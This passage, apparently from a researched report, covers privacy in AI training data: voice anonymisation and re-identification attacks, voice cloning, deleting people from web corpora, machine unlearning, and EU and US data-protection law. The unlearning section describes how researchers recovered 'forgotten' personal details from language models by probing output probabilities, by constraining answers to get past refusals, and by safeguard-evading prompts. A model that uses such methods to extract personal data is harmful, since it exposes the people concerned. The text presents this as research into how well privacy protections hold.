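| T8-1, transcribes and reads aloud | 49.5% | 3.8% | 31% |

The words remained easy to recognise. Even T8-1, which hid speakers almost perfectly, raised the error rate only from about one word in 54 to one in 27. But it removed nearly all the emotion from the speech, and the program almost never detected sadness in T8-1's output.

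T10-2 looks like the best compromise, but its team did not anonymise the attacker's training speech as the rules required, which may have weakened the attacker and inflated the score. T8-5 transcribed about 60% of recordings and used voice conversion on the rest. That kind of conversion typically scored no more than 10% by itself, so people in the converted recordings are probably much easier to identify than T8-5's average of 41.3% suggests.

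Averages can also hide differences between men and women. On the original recordings, the EER was 8.8% for women and 0.4% for men, so the matching software recognised men far more reliably. With one of the anonymisation systems, the EER was 34% for women and 20% for men.

The challenge tested whether programs trained on ordinary speech could still understand anonymised recordings. But a developer who wants to anonymise a training corpus needs to know whether a model trained on altered voices works on ordinary ones.

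### Attackers that train on anonymised speech

The EER depends on the attacker as well as the anonymisation. Matching software trained on ordinary speech relies mainly on timbre, which anonymisation changes the most. Software trained on anonymised speech has to use whatever still differs between speakers, such as how long they hold particular sounds.

B4 and B5, two systems that the organisers supplied, show how much the attacker's training matters. *Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation* (Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues, 2026) attacked them with matching software that had not been trained on anonymised speech. *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (Panariello, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used the official attackers from the 2024 and 2026 challenges, which had been trained on anonymised speech.

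| Attacker's matching software | EER for B4 | EER for B5 |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on timbre | 49.5% | 48.7% |
| Relies on rhythm, accent and speaking style | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| 2024 attacker, trained on anonymised speech | 30.3% | 34.3% |
| 2026 attacker, also trained on 9,000 hours of converted voices | 14.3% | 21.3% |

B4 seems to offer perfect privacy against the weakest attacker, but the strongest finds about 86% of true matches. The last row may slightly exaggerate the improvement because the 2026 test added pairs of one man and one woman, who may be easier to tell apart.

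Developers of anonymisation systems usually test their own work, so a weak attack can make a weak system look good. In 2025 the organisers ran a separate contest for attackers. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2025) report in *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* that the best attackers lowered the EER of seven leading systems by 25% to 44%, although the best of those systems still scored above 25%. The report by Tomashenko and colleagues on the 2024 challenge gives the lowest scores as 20% or more in one passage and under 20% in another.

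One attacker in the 2025 contest had trained only on text. Two recordings of the same audiobook reader may well come from the same book, so their vocabulary alone can suggest a match.

Results in *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, by Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, show how much rhythm and intonation reveal about a speaker's identity. The plan compares two systems that transcribe speech and resynthesise it. One reuses the speaker's original timing, pitch and loudness, and the other generates them from the transcript. Averaged over French, Spanish, English and German, the equal error rate (EER), which is higher when speakers are harder to recognise, was 11.8% for the first system and 40.5% for the second. However, the second system also reduced emotion recognition from 79% on the original recordings to 25%, the same as guessing, and raised word errors from about 6% to 22%.

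Accents also survive to varying degrees. Bakari and colleagues used software that recognised 13 English accents correctly 57% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 28% after B4 and to 8%, no better than guessing, after B5. B4 protected some groups much better than others, as the software still recognised accents from England 62% of the time but Malaysian accents only 2% of the time.

*A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* (2026) found that few speakers were consistently easy or hard to identify, because each speaker's risk depended strongly on the anonymisation method and the attack. A curator therefore can't easily reduce the risk of re-identification by leaving out the most recognisable people.

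Panariello and colleagues propose also protecting the ordinary recordings, such as videos meant for social media, that an attacker would use as references. They add faint noise that makes the anonymisation software garble these recordings when the attacker tries to prepare them for matching. This raised B4's EER from 14% to 45%. A milder version that reached about the same EER increased word errors in the ordinary recordings from 1.9% to 7.0%. The noise has to be added before a recording is posted, so the method can't help with untreated recordings that are already online.

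### Speech corpora from the web

Miao and colleagues report that OpenAI trained its transcription model Whisper-large-v3 on one million hours of audio with rough transcripts and four million hours with model-generated transcripts. Together that is about 570 years of audio. OpenAI has not released the recordings, so people can't check whether their voices are in them.

Microsoft trained WavLM, the model behind the 2026 attacker, on 94,000 hours of recordings from Libri-Light, which contains audiobooks read by volunteers; VoxPopuli, which contains European Parliament proceedings; and GigaSpeech, which includes podcasts and YouTube videos. The volunteers gave their recordings to the public and the politicians spoke on the record, but a podcast guest may have agreed only to the podcast.

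Miao and colleagues mention no alteration of the voices in any of these collections. The only altered speech in the attacker's training material is the 9,000 hours of converted voices and the anonymised recordings, which researchers altered to make the attacker better at identifying people. For the converted recordings, they changed audiobook readers' voices to those of people in VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity interviews from YouTube. By King's definition that is impersonation, though it was done for research.

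Some curators rely on rules instead of altering voices. *TidyVoice 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2026) describes a contest to build software that can tell whether two recordings have the same speaker. The contest uses recordings that volunteers contributed to Mozilla's Common Voice, and it forbids participants from identifying the speakers or linking them to outside records. The rule may work for research teams that want to stay in the competition, but it does not bind anyone who obtains the recordings some other way.

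### Voice cloning

Voice cloning creates a synthetic copy of a person's voice from a relatively small amount of their speech. King reports that the most common approach in published research is to give a trained model a short sample of the voice, with no further training. The same technology can hide a speaker by replacing their voice with another. *Your Voice Cloning System is Secretly a Voice Anonymizer* (2026) turns the cloning model XTTSv2 into an anonymisation system without retraining it. *LiveAnon* (2026), which anonymises live speech, takes its replacement voice from a three-second sample.

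When someone recognises a voice in a recording, the harm depends on what the speaker actually said. Someone who can imitate the voice can make the speaker appear to say anything, so a cooking video is as useful for this as a confession. The imitator can target relatives and employers, or systems that verify customers by voice, which King says can be highly vulnerable. He adds that detectors perform poorly on speech from unfamiliar generation methods, and that all of them wrongly label some genuine recordings as fake.

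Voice cloning also has good uses. The term probably comes from researchers who made synthetic voices for people with motor neurone disease, which can take away speech. The technology is similar to that used in harmful cloning, but these patients wanted a copy of their voice.

Anonymising a training corpus could make its speakers harder to recognise, but it would do little to prevent imitation. A model that can copy a voice from a short sample need not have trained on that voice, so the victim's recordings may never have been in the corpus. Deleting a person's recordings from the corpus would not protect that person either if an impersonator could find a few seconds of their speech online.

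## Deleting people from training corpora and trained models

A wedding guest may want a picture that the photographer posted online removed from CommonPool, especially if the caption gives her name. She would have to deal with the photographer's website, Common Crawl's archive, the curators' table of links, everyone who has downloaded the pictures, and the developers who have trained models on them, because each can delete only part of what she wants removed.

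### The original website

The photographer can delete the picture in minutes, which is probably the most useful thing anyone can do for the guest. CommonPool contains only web addresses, so anyone who runs the download script afterwards gets an error instead of the picture. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their sample in April 2025, 21.4% of the links failed, though all had worked when the curators built the dataset two years earlier. The table shows three of the reasons and how many links each would affect in the full dataset.

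| Reason for failure | Share of failed links | Links in the full dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Dead link | 35.4% | about 970 million |
| Server refused permission | 19.0% | about 520 million |
| Host had tagged the image "do not crawl" | 1.9% | about 51 million |

Probably few of these failures resulted from deletion requests. Websites often close or move their files, and more than half of the failed links led to sites from which nothing would download any more. Some of the pictures that hosts refused to send to the script still opened in an ordinary browser, so those hosts were probably blocking automated visitors in general.

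Deleting a picture from its website does not delete its row in the dataset's table. The caption stays, so if it names a wedding guest, new users would still learn that the guest was at the wedding. People who downloaded the dataset earlier would still have the picture. About 50 million of CommonPool's links lead to a single website that now shows a login page. The researchers could not tell whether the login page was there when the curators copied the images, but the captions remain available either way.

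The picture may also be on other websites, as some of the résumés in CommonPool were. If a Pinterest user saved the wedding photograph, the guest would need to find that copy too.

A photographer who wants to keep a picture online but out of AI datasets has fewer options. CommonPool's download script ignores robots.txt, for what one of the tool's developers called practical reasons, so the photographer would have to put a "do not crawl" tag on every picture instead. The tag arrives with the picture, so by then the server has already used bandwidth to send it. In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use and Protect the Commons*, which covers AI more broadly, Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) complain that technology firms sometimes ignore such signals, get around limits on how fast they may download, or hide where their requests come from.

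### Common Crawl's archive

If Common Crawl visited the photographer's site before the deletion, its archive still contains the page with the picture's URL and caption. The site's owner can block future crawls with robots.txt, but removing pages already in the archive is much harder, as news publishers have discovered.

The New York Times asked Common Crawl to remove its articles in July 2023, and the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers, did the same a year later. In December 2024 Common Crawl's lawyer told the alliance that about 50% of its members' content was gone. Other publishers heard that the work was 50%, then 70%, then 80% complete. In November 2025 Alex Reisner, a journalist at The Atlantic, examined the archive and found that it still contained large quantities of these publishers' articles. According to PPC Land, which summarised the investigation, none of the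 content files appeared to have changed since 2016. Common Crawl's search page also showed "no captures" of the Times's website for every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained its articles. At least one publisher had concluded from this page that its material was gone.

Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, denied that the organisation had lied to publishers. In *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), he explained that nobody can edit the archive's files after publication without breaking their integrity. Common Crawl instead leaves the publishers' addresses out of later crawls and hides them from its search tools. By this account, the archive may still hold a page even when a search for it returns "no captures".

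Skrenta and Reisner therefore agree that the old files are unchanged, and anyone who downloads them still gets the articles. They disagree about whether Common Crawl made this clear. It is difficult to see how Common Crawl could have removed half of a publisher's content from files that nobody can edit, unless "removed" meant hidden from the search page. Skrenta did not answer when Reisner asked where the percentages came from.

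The fixed format is useful because researchers who cite an archive need it to stay the same. Common Crawl could presumably write new files without the disputed pages and withdraw the old ones, but that would be expensive for an archive of many petabytes (millions of gigabytes). According to *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026), lawyers for the trade body Digital Content Next wrote that Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed it was complying with a request, then said after long delays that the cost of solving technical problems prevented it from doing so.

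Pressure from publishers has continued. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reported in April that 20 publishers, including CNN and NBC, had opted out and that their trade association had urged Common Crawl to honour removal requests.

In September 2025, Common Crawl published a registry of every legal opt-out request it had received, because many users of its data did not know about them (Common Crawl, 2025). Developers can use the registry to drop those websites from a corpus. However, the entries come from website owners, and one covers more than 900 news sites. The wedding guest does not own a website, so she would have to persuade the photographer to request an opt-out.

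Removing her page from the archive would not affect datasets others have already made from it. PPC Land counts more than 50 of these, with tens of millions of downloads. Stefan Baack, then a researcher at Mozilla, suggested that Common Crawl require users to credit it, which would make the data easier to trace. Skrenta rejected the idea, telling Reisner, "We can't police that whole thing."

### The table of links

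Dataset curators can delete a row easily, but the person pictured has to find it first. In September 2022 a San Francisco artist who goes by Lapine found her medical photographs in LAION-5B, the forerunner of CommonPool. A doctor had taken them in 2013, according to Ars Technica's *Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set* (2022). PetaPixel's *Shocked Artist Finds Private Medical Photos in AI Training Data Set* (2022) adds that she had explicitly refused permission to share them. She found them through Have I Been Trained, a site that lets artists check whether AI developers have used their work.

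A member of the LAION team referred her to the website that hosted the photographs. Skrenta, whose archive supplied much of LAION-5B's data, has said that LAION is responsible for filtering what it takes. Fortune (2024) reported that when a researcher found children's photographs in the dataset, LAION replied that it was a nonprofit run by volunteers and would do its part to help. Each answer is partly fair, since the website did hold the files and LAION did choose the links, but a person can follow every referral without anyone deleting anything.

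LAION acted more firmly when the images were illegal. In December 2023 Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center reported more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in the dataset (Fortune (2023)). LAION withdrew all five billion links, and eight months later it published a new version without the links that researchers had identified. Curators can therefore withdraw and clean a dataset even when only a tiny fraction of it is at issue. But the withdrawal did not remove copies that developers had already made, and Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had already been trained on parts of the dataset.

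LAION-5B once had a search page, which its curators recommended to people who wanted to find and remove their pictures. The page is no longer online, though anyone can run its code. Hugging Face, which hosts CommonPool, works with a tool called Spawning that lets people search for their data and have it removed.

Good search tools also create a risk. A page that let the wedding guest find her picture by typing her name or uploading a portrait would also let a former partner find it. Street View mostly avoids this problem because people search it by place, so they have to know where someone was before they can look for them.

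### Opting out of The Stack

Programmers can find their own work in training data more easily. BigCode, an open project that trains AI models to write software, publishes The Stack, a large collection of public source code. BigCode's tool "Am I in The Stack?" shows people which of their repositories (the folders that hold a software project) are in the dataset, and they can ask BigCode to remove them.

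Few people have opted out. According to The Turing Way, an online handbook on research practice, 44 people had done so by the time BigCode processed the data for its StarCoder model. A commenter on Hugging Face later counted over 1,700 requests. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that the training release of the dataset's third version contains 173 million repositories. Even if every request had covered 100 repositories, the requests would have covered only about 0.1% of that number. By comparison, 2.89% of households in the German cities objected to Street View.

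Many programmers may not mind, since their licences allow anyone to copy the code. Others have probably never heard of the dataset, because it did not get the magazine advertisements and political rows that made Street View famous in Germany. Some also lack the authority to request removal. A contributor to the NixOS software project wrote in NixOS Discourse's *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"* that only the organisation's administrators could request the removal of its repositories. The wedding guest is in a similar position, because the photograph belongs to somebody else.

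A successful request to remove code from The Stack takes effect only in the next version. In an exchange titled *Legal issue(s)*, project owner valknight asked Hugging Face to stop distributing every copy until it had removed the project, and was sent to the opt-out form, which promised exclusion from "the next iteration". In a complaint with the same title, another owner, arborelia, reported that version 2.1 no longer contained the code in question, but that Hugging Face was still distributing version 2.0.1 and BigCode had trained StarCoder2 on it. Arborelia added that The Stack's own terms require users to move to the latest version.

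Such a rule is worth having, but it depends on people obeying it. CommonPool's licence doesn't restrict commercial use, and nobody keeps a list of the teams that hold copies. Hong and colleagues reported 2.2 million downloads, half a million of them in October 2024. To reach every copy, the guest would have to write to each developer, and each would have to search its own files. If she sent the picture, they could search for close matches by computer, but she wouldn't know which developers to ask.

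### Why a trained model does not change

Suppose a developer agrees and deletes both the picture and the caption. A model that has already trained on them stays exactly as it was, because it does not look anything up in the corpus when it answers. What it learned is in its numerical settings, written θ, which training adjusts a little after each batch of examples:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · g(x(t), θ(t))

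Here x(t) is the batch at step t, g is the direction in which the error on that batch grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. If the guest's picture was in batch 1,000, a developer who had saved that adjustment could reverse it. But every later adjustment was calculated from settings that her picture had already shifted, so reversing that one would not undo its effect on the rest.

Most pictures have only a tiny effect on a trained model, and nobody could recover them from it. The effect matters when a model has memorised something. Researchers have no simple way to find the parameters that hold one person's data and erase them, so a developer who receives a deletion request can retrain without that data, try to make the model unlearn it, or filter the model's answers.

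### Retraining, unlearning and filtering

Retraining from scratch without the guest's data is the only method certain to remove it. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call this computationally infeasible when the material to remove is a tiny part of a very large corpus. That is true of retraining after every request, but developers regularly train new models anyway, and they could leave out the data of everyone who has asked since the last one. The guest would have to wait for the next model, and people could keep using the old one, possibly indefinitely if the developer has published the model's weights.

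Machine unlearning changes an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Developers usually do this by briefly training the model further to raise its error on that data. They also include some ordinary examples so that the model doesn't get worse at other tasks. This takes far less computation than retraining, but it is unclear whether the information is gone or only harder to extract.

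A filter changes a model's inputs or outputs without changing the model itself. It can rewrite questions about a person or block an answer that contains a phone number. Hu and colleagues also describe a subtler method, which trains a second model to reproduce the unwanted material and subtracts its predictions from those of the main model. The developer then has to keep a model trained to reproduce the material that someone asked to have removed.

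Filters work immediately and a developer can correct them at any time, so they are the obvious way to deal with an urgent complaint. Their drawbacks are also considerable:

- A filter on a name affects everyone who shares it, like the Ohio resident called Jim Carrey.
- The developer must keep a list of the people who objected, which is itself personal data.
- If a chatbot talks about anyone except one private person, users can guess that this person asked for silence, much as a blurred house in Germany showed that someone there had objected.
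- Anyone who can download the model can run it without the filter.

### Whether unlearned information returns

Hu and colleagues tested unlearning on 400 invented people, each with a name, a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a social insurance number. They trained two open models, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B, until the models had memorised all of these details, then used five unlearning methods to remove a few of them.

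Researchers recovered up to 97% of the postcodes that one method had seemed to remove perfectly from a model. The model produced nonsense when asked for the postcodes, but it still gave a probability to each possible next character. At each position, the researchers picked the least likely letter or the least likely digit, depending on which belonged there.

The trick works because unlearning had made the right answer so unlikely that it stood out. If a model has never seen a postcode, the digit it considers least likely is no better than a guess, but if unlearning has made a 7 much less likely than the other nine digits, the answer was probably 7. To check this, the researchers tried the same trick on a model trained without the details in question, and it revealed nothing about the postcodes or insurance numbers.

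The 97% comes from the postcodes of only five invented people. It also measures matching characters, so a postcode with one wrong letter still counts as mostly recovered. Even so, guessing would get far fewer characters right, and the trick worked on all four kinds of detail.

Another method trains the model to answer "I don't know". The researchers got around this by again allowing only characters that could belong to the answer, this time taking the most likely ones. The table shows the model's average error: the share of wrong answers for blood type, and a measure of how far off the answer was for the other details.

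| Detail | Error when asked normally | Error after the workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Blood type | 85% | 10% |
| Year of birth | 82% | 3% |
| Postcode | 47% | 13% |
| Social insurance number | 53% | 33% |

An error of 3% for the year of birth means the answers were off by about seven months on average. Although the model had learned to refuse, it still retained nearly all the birth years.

A third method, negative preference optimisation, resisted these tricks better, partly because it had removed less. A broader search that kept many candidate postcodes still came closer to the true one than the same number of random guesses. In general, the settings that made recovery difficult also damaged the model's other abilities.

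The recovery tricks require access to the model's internal probabilities, which ordinary chatbot users don't have, so they matter most for models that anyone can download. But simpler attacks also work on unlearned models. *Rethinking Benign Relearning (2026)* lists studies in which researchers recovered the forgotten information by rephrasing a question, translating it into another language, or adding text designed to get around the model's safeguards. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition (2026)* found that the forgotten data could still be read from a model's internal calculations with a simple method. As a remedy, it proposes a risk score that helps the model decline sensitive questions, which comes close to a filter.

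Hu and colleagues deliberately made their models memorise everything, whereas a model may memorise nothing about the wedding guest if her name appeared only once in its training data, in a caption. The results of Luo and colleagues also suggest that such memorisation is uncommon, so unlearning may be unnecessary for many people. It is most relevant to details that a model demonstrably reproduces, which are also the details that the tests above recovered.

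Unlearning one person's details could expose other people's. Hu and colleagues point out that nobody can work out one person's insurance number from another's, which suggests that a developer could remove one without affecting the other. But Borkar and colleagues found that a model retrained without some e-mail addresses began to reveal others. After each round of deletions, a developer would need to test again for leaks, including leaks about people who never requested deletion.

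### Cost and proof of deletion

Cost is a weaker objection to deleting many people's data on a schedule than to deleting one person's data immediately. A program can remove a thousand addresses from a table of 12.8 billion rows in the same pass as one. Common Crawl could rewrite its archive once a year, and developers can apply all pending requests whenever they train a new model. Each request adds the cost of checking who is asking, but Google handled those checks for the German objections by hiring extra staff. LAION's volunteers could not do the same, though the companies that train models on its data could perhaps pay for the checks.

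Finding every copy is harder, and more money would solve only part of the problem. Google controlled every published copy of its Street View images, and people could check the map to see whether it had blurred their house.

The wedding guest can check the photographer's page in the same way, and perhaps the table of links. She cannot inspect a developer's disks, and a search page can mislead her, as Common Crawl's misled a publisher. If she asks a chatbot about herself and it answers that it doesn't know, the developer may have retrained the model without her data, made it unlearn her details or blocked her name, or the model may never have learned anything about her. She would get the same answer in each case, so a developer's request form is much more useful if it states which remedy the developer will use, on which models, and by when. Independent testers could then check the promise with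 methods like Hu's, if the developer let them examine the model and kept a record of what it was supposed to forget.

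## Rules and datasets that limit what is collected

The wedding guest would have nothing to delete if nobody had collected her picture. Data-protection law can sometimes prevent such collection, and developers can choose material with fewer people in it.

### The legal test for scraped data in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires anyone who collects personal data to have at least one of six lawful bases. Consent is the best known, but it rarely works for scraping, according to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The EDPB succeeded the Article 29 Working Party, which had negotiated with Google over Street View. It published the guidelines as a draft in July 2026 and took comments until 30 October.

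A scraper has no contact with the people in its data and usually cannot identify them all, so it cannot ask for their consent. The EDPB adds that posting a picture publicly does not count as consent to scraping, and neither does a website's lack of a robots.txt file.

Private developers therefore usually rely on legitimate interests, a basis with three conditions:

1. **Interest.** The developer must have a lawful, clearly stated and real purpose. Building a chatbot can qualify.
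2. **Necessity.** The personal data must serve that purpose, and no equally effective but less intrusive method may exist. A developer that could manage with a narrower crawl or artificial data fails here.
3. **Balance.** The interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh the developer's interest.

Most disputes concern the balance. Regulators consider how sensitive the data is, how much of it there is, what could happen to the people and whether they could have expected this use. If the balance goes against the developer, extra safeguards can tip it back, but they must go beyond what the law requires anyway. The EDPB gives worked examples:

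| Situation | The EDPB's view |
|---|---|
| An open platform tells users that others may scrape their posts | Users can reasonably expect it |
| A platform blocks scrapers and bars AI training on users' data | Users cannot reasonably expect it |
| A company collects public voice recordings for a voice generator and adds no protection | It cannot rely on legitimate interests |
| A developer of a text model uses only pages that people clearly made public themselves, limits memorisation, lists its sources and helps people exercise their rights | The balance generally favours the developer |

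The wedding guest fits none of these neatly, because the photographer posted the picture and the guest may not know it is online. A company that trained on CommonPool with the default settings would probably have a weak case under the draft, because the script ignores current robots.txt files and leaves names in the captions. It could not blame the curators, because the EDPB holds that a scraper and a developer who reuses its dataset are, in principle, each responsible for their own part.

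Developers must normally also tell people that they hold their data. The EDPB excuses them from contacting everyone individually if the effort would be disproportionate, for example when the data is 20 years of forum posts by people they cannot reach. They must then publish a notice instead, ideally with a searchable list of the pages they scraped. But if a developer scrapes data from a closed group of 5,000 people, and the data includes their names and e-mail addresses, it should write to each of them.

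The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that if someone collects a mixed dataset in bulk and can't separate its contents, one sensitive item makes processing the whole set unlawful unless an exception applies. Any large web corpus contains such items. The EDPB proposes a solution based on a 2019 judgment about search engines, in which the court applied the ban on processing sensitive data only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A developer that collected sensitive data only incidentally could benefit from similar leeway, but it would have to filter its sources, delete sensitive data that it finds or that people report, test the model for leaks and block sensitive output.

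An article in the National Law Review objects that a search engine can undo the harm, whereas an output filter only hides data that remains in the model's weights. The objection is strong for models that anyone can download and run without the filter, but weaker for sensitive details that a model never memorised.

### When a model is itself personal data

Ireland's data protection authority asked the EDPB in 2024 whether a trained model still counts as personal data. The EDPB concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that it depends on the model. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that somebody could extract their data directly from the model or that the model would reveal it in response to questions. Regulators apply the same test of reasonably likely means to models and blurred photographs.

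The word "every" makes this test demanding. A developer fails it if the model reliably reproduces even one person's address, however rare leaks are on average. The EDPB also considers that inaccurate data a model has inferred statistically may be personal, so Luo's finding that models often guess e-mail addresses rather than remember them might give a developer only limited help.

Regulators may demand more evidence of anonymity for a model that anyone can download than for one that only employees use. They should look at how the developer chose its sources, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and which attacks it tested. Passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks it covered. A model trained to imitate one person's voice can never be anonymous, because its purpose is to reproduce something about that person.

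The EDPB also lists safeguards that regulators may take into account when a developer has scraped its data:

- leaving out publications that could put particular people at risk, and intrusive websites
- respecting robots.txt and similar objections
- limiting collection to certain periods
- keeping an opt-out list that people can join before the scraping starts
- waiting between collection and training, so that people have time to object
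- replacing names and e-mail addresses with invented ones

In 2024, the EDPB gave respecting robots.txt only as an example of a safeguard that might help a developer. In its 2026 draft, it says developers "should" exclude websites that clearly oppose scraping, as part of collecting no more data than they need. If the EDPB keeps this wording, excluding those sites will count less in a developer's favour in the balancing test, which considers only safeguards that are not already compulsory.

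A regulator that finds a model was trained unlawfully can fine the developer, pause its use of the data, or order it to delete some or all of the dataset, or even the model. In a US precedent from 2021, the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition algorithms it had developed with users' pictures.

What unlawful training means for later use depends on whether the model still contains personal data.

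| Model after unlawful training | Later use |
|---|---|
| Contains personal data, same company uses it | The earlier breach can count against the company in a new balancing test, and an order to delete data can stop its use |
| Contains personal data, another company uses it | The second company should have checked where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had found a breach |
| Anonymous | The GDPR does not apply to running the model, though regulators can still act against the training |

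The last row gives developers a good reason to prevent memorisation. It also means a company could scrape data unlawfully, pay a fine and keep using the model trained on it, unless the regulator ordered the company to delete the model.

### ChatGPT, Meta and Clearview AI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first Western regulator to halt a major chatbot. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because it saw no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after publishing more information, asking users to confirm their age and adding a form for objecting to training, which people without an account could also use. It kept the models it had already trained, so the halt changed about as much as Austria's suspension of Street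 View.

In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome reportedly annulled the fine in March 2026. OpenAI had meanwhile set up its European headquarters in Dublin, so the Garante passed the case file to the Irish authority, which now leads supervision of the company.

Meta did better in court. It announced in April 2025 that it would train AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU, and a German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, applied for an injunction. The Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused it on 23 May 2025, four days before the training was due to start. The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective alternative. They gave weight to several of its safeguards:

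- It would use only posts that were already public and that search engines could find.
- Users had several weeks to object or to make their posts private.
- Meta would remove direct identifiers such as full names, e-mail addresses and phone numbers from the training data.

On sensitive data about third parties, the court held that the ban takes effect when the person concerned asks for removal, reasoning much as the EDPB later did. The ruling cannot be appealed further, but it came in summary proceedings, so a court hearing the full case could still decide differently.

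Meta's opt-out covers only a user's own posts, so someone who appears in a friend's public wedding album depends on the friend, or on Meta recognising them from a separate complaint. Removing the person's name from the post does little if the picture shows their face.

Clearview AI, an American company, has copied tens of billions of pictures of faces from the web and sells the police a tool that takes one photograph of a person and finds others. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and France added €5.2 million when the company did not comply. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024 and complained that the earlier fines had not changed its conduct.

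Clearview has no office in the EU and maintains that the GDPR does not apply to it, so regulators have struggled to collect fines from it. In Britain, a tribunal cancelled a £7.5 million fine in 2023, ruling that the regulator had no power over a company that served foreign police forces. A higher tribunal rejected that reasoning in October 2025 and sent the case back. Google could not have ignored regulators so easily, because it had offices, advertisers and camera cars in the countries concerned.

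### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would add an Article 88c to the GDPR allowing developers to process personal data for AI, including training, on the basis of legitimate interests. The part that postpones deadlines in the EU's AI Act has applied since July 2026, but the part on data is still a proposal (Cornelißen 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*).

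The member states changed their position on the article during the year. In April they opposed it, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. This was stricter than the view of the EU's data protection authorities, which Agence Europe says favoured the idea with safeguards. By June, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), much of the reform had moved into recitals, the explanatory passages of a law, which are not binding in the same way as its articles. Industry groups complained in a *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that a recital would not give businesses enough certainty.

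The member states restored the article, now numbered 88bis, in their negotiating position of 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, but *AI* (2026), by the privacy group noyb, describes the article as passing with Germany's support. Both may be right, since Germany could have backed the article and rejected the package for other reasons, such as the cookie rules.

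Supporters and critics disagree about how much the article would change. Cornelißen points out that many developers already rely on legitimate interests and that the new text would settle whether they may. Schrems calls it a "digital expropriation" because he expects AI companies' commercial interests to prevail automatically over people's rights. The Council's text refers to the right to object and to the duty to put legal obligations into practice, but noyb notes that both would apply anyway. Much depends on whether courts would still carry out the balancing test in each case. There is a reasonable argument that they would, because the article refers to the existing legal basis, which includes that test.

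According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states also rejected the Commission's proposed narrower definition of personal data, under which data that could be used to identify someone would not necessarily have counted as personal.

None of this is law as of December 2026. The European Parliament must agree on a position before negotiations with the member states and the Commission can begin, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found that positions in Parliament still differed widely in October. Until the three institutions agree, the current balancing test applies.

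### "Publicly available" information in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. About 20 states have their own, and these typically exempt "publicly available" information, which can exclude a public picture from the law's protection entirely. In the EU, the fact that a picture is public is one consideration in the balancing test.

The definitions cover more than official records. California's includes information that a business reasonably believes the person, or widely distributed media, lawfully made available to the public. It also includes information from someone to whom the person disclosed it without restricting the audience. The wedding guest's picture may qualify that way if posing for the photographer counts as disclosure, since she is unlikely to have told him who could see it.

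The exemption has limits that matter for web corpora:

- **Lawfulness.** Medical photographs that someone leaked, like those Lapine found in LAION-5B, are not lawfully public. A curator who has never looked at a picture also has a poor basis for believing that it is.
- **Biometric data.** California does not treat biometric information that a business collects without the person's knowledge as publicly available. Ordinary photographs are not necessarily biometric, but measurements of a face can be.
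- **Models.** A California law in force since 2025 makes clear that personal information can exist inside an AI system that is able to output it. This resembles the EDPB's position, though the exemption for public information still applies.

Even without the exemption, these laws would do little to protect the wedding guest. California's law applies to businesses above a certain size, and generally not to nonprofits such as Common Crawl. Its right to deletion covers information a business collected from the person, so it would not include a picture scraped from a photographer's site.

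Hong and colleagues want lawmakers to rethink the exemption so that it limits indiscriminate scraping. Their audit supports this change, because it found passports and children's medical details on pages that anyone could open. The people concerned had not necessarily chosen to publish this information.

A narrower law can be stronger, as in Illinois. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry, has no general exemption for public pictures, and lets individuals sue. Clearview settled a case under the act in 2022 by agreeing to stop selling its face database to most private companies throughout the United States. In 2025 a judge approved the settlement of a separate class action, in which Clearview had so little money that it offered class members a 23% stake in the company, worth about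 $52 million at the time.

### Whether public data is fair to use

The American law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue in *The Great Scrape* (2025) that mass scraping conflicts with nearly every principle underlying privacy law. People get no notice and give no consent, and scrapers take far more data than they need and use it for purposes those people did not choose. Solove and Hartzog reject the idea that information loses all protection once it is online. Details on an obscure page are hard to find, which protects people, and scraping billions of such pages removes that protection. They would still allow scraping that serves the public interest, under conditions that protect the people concerned.

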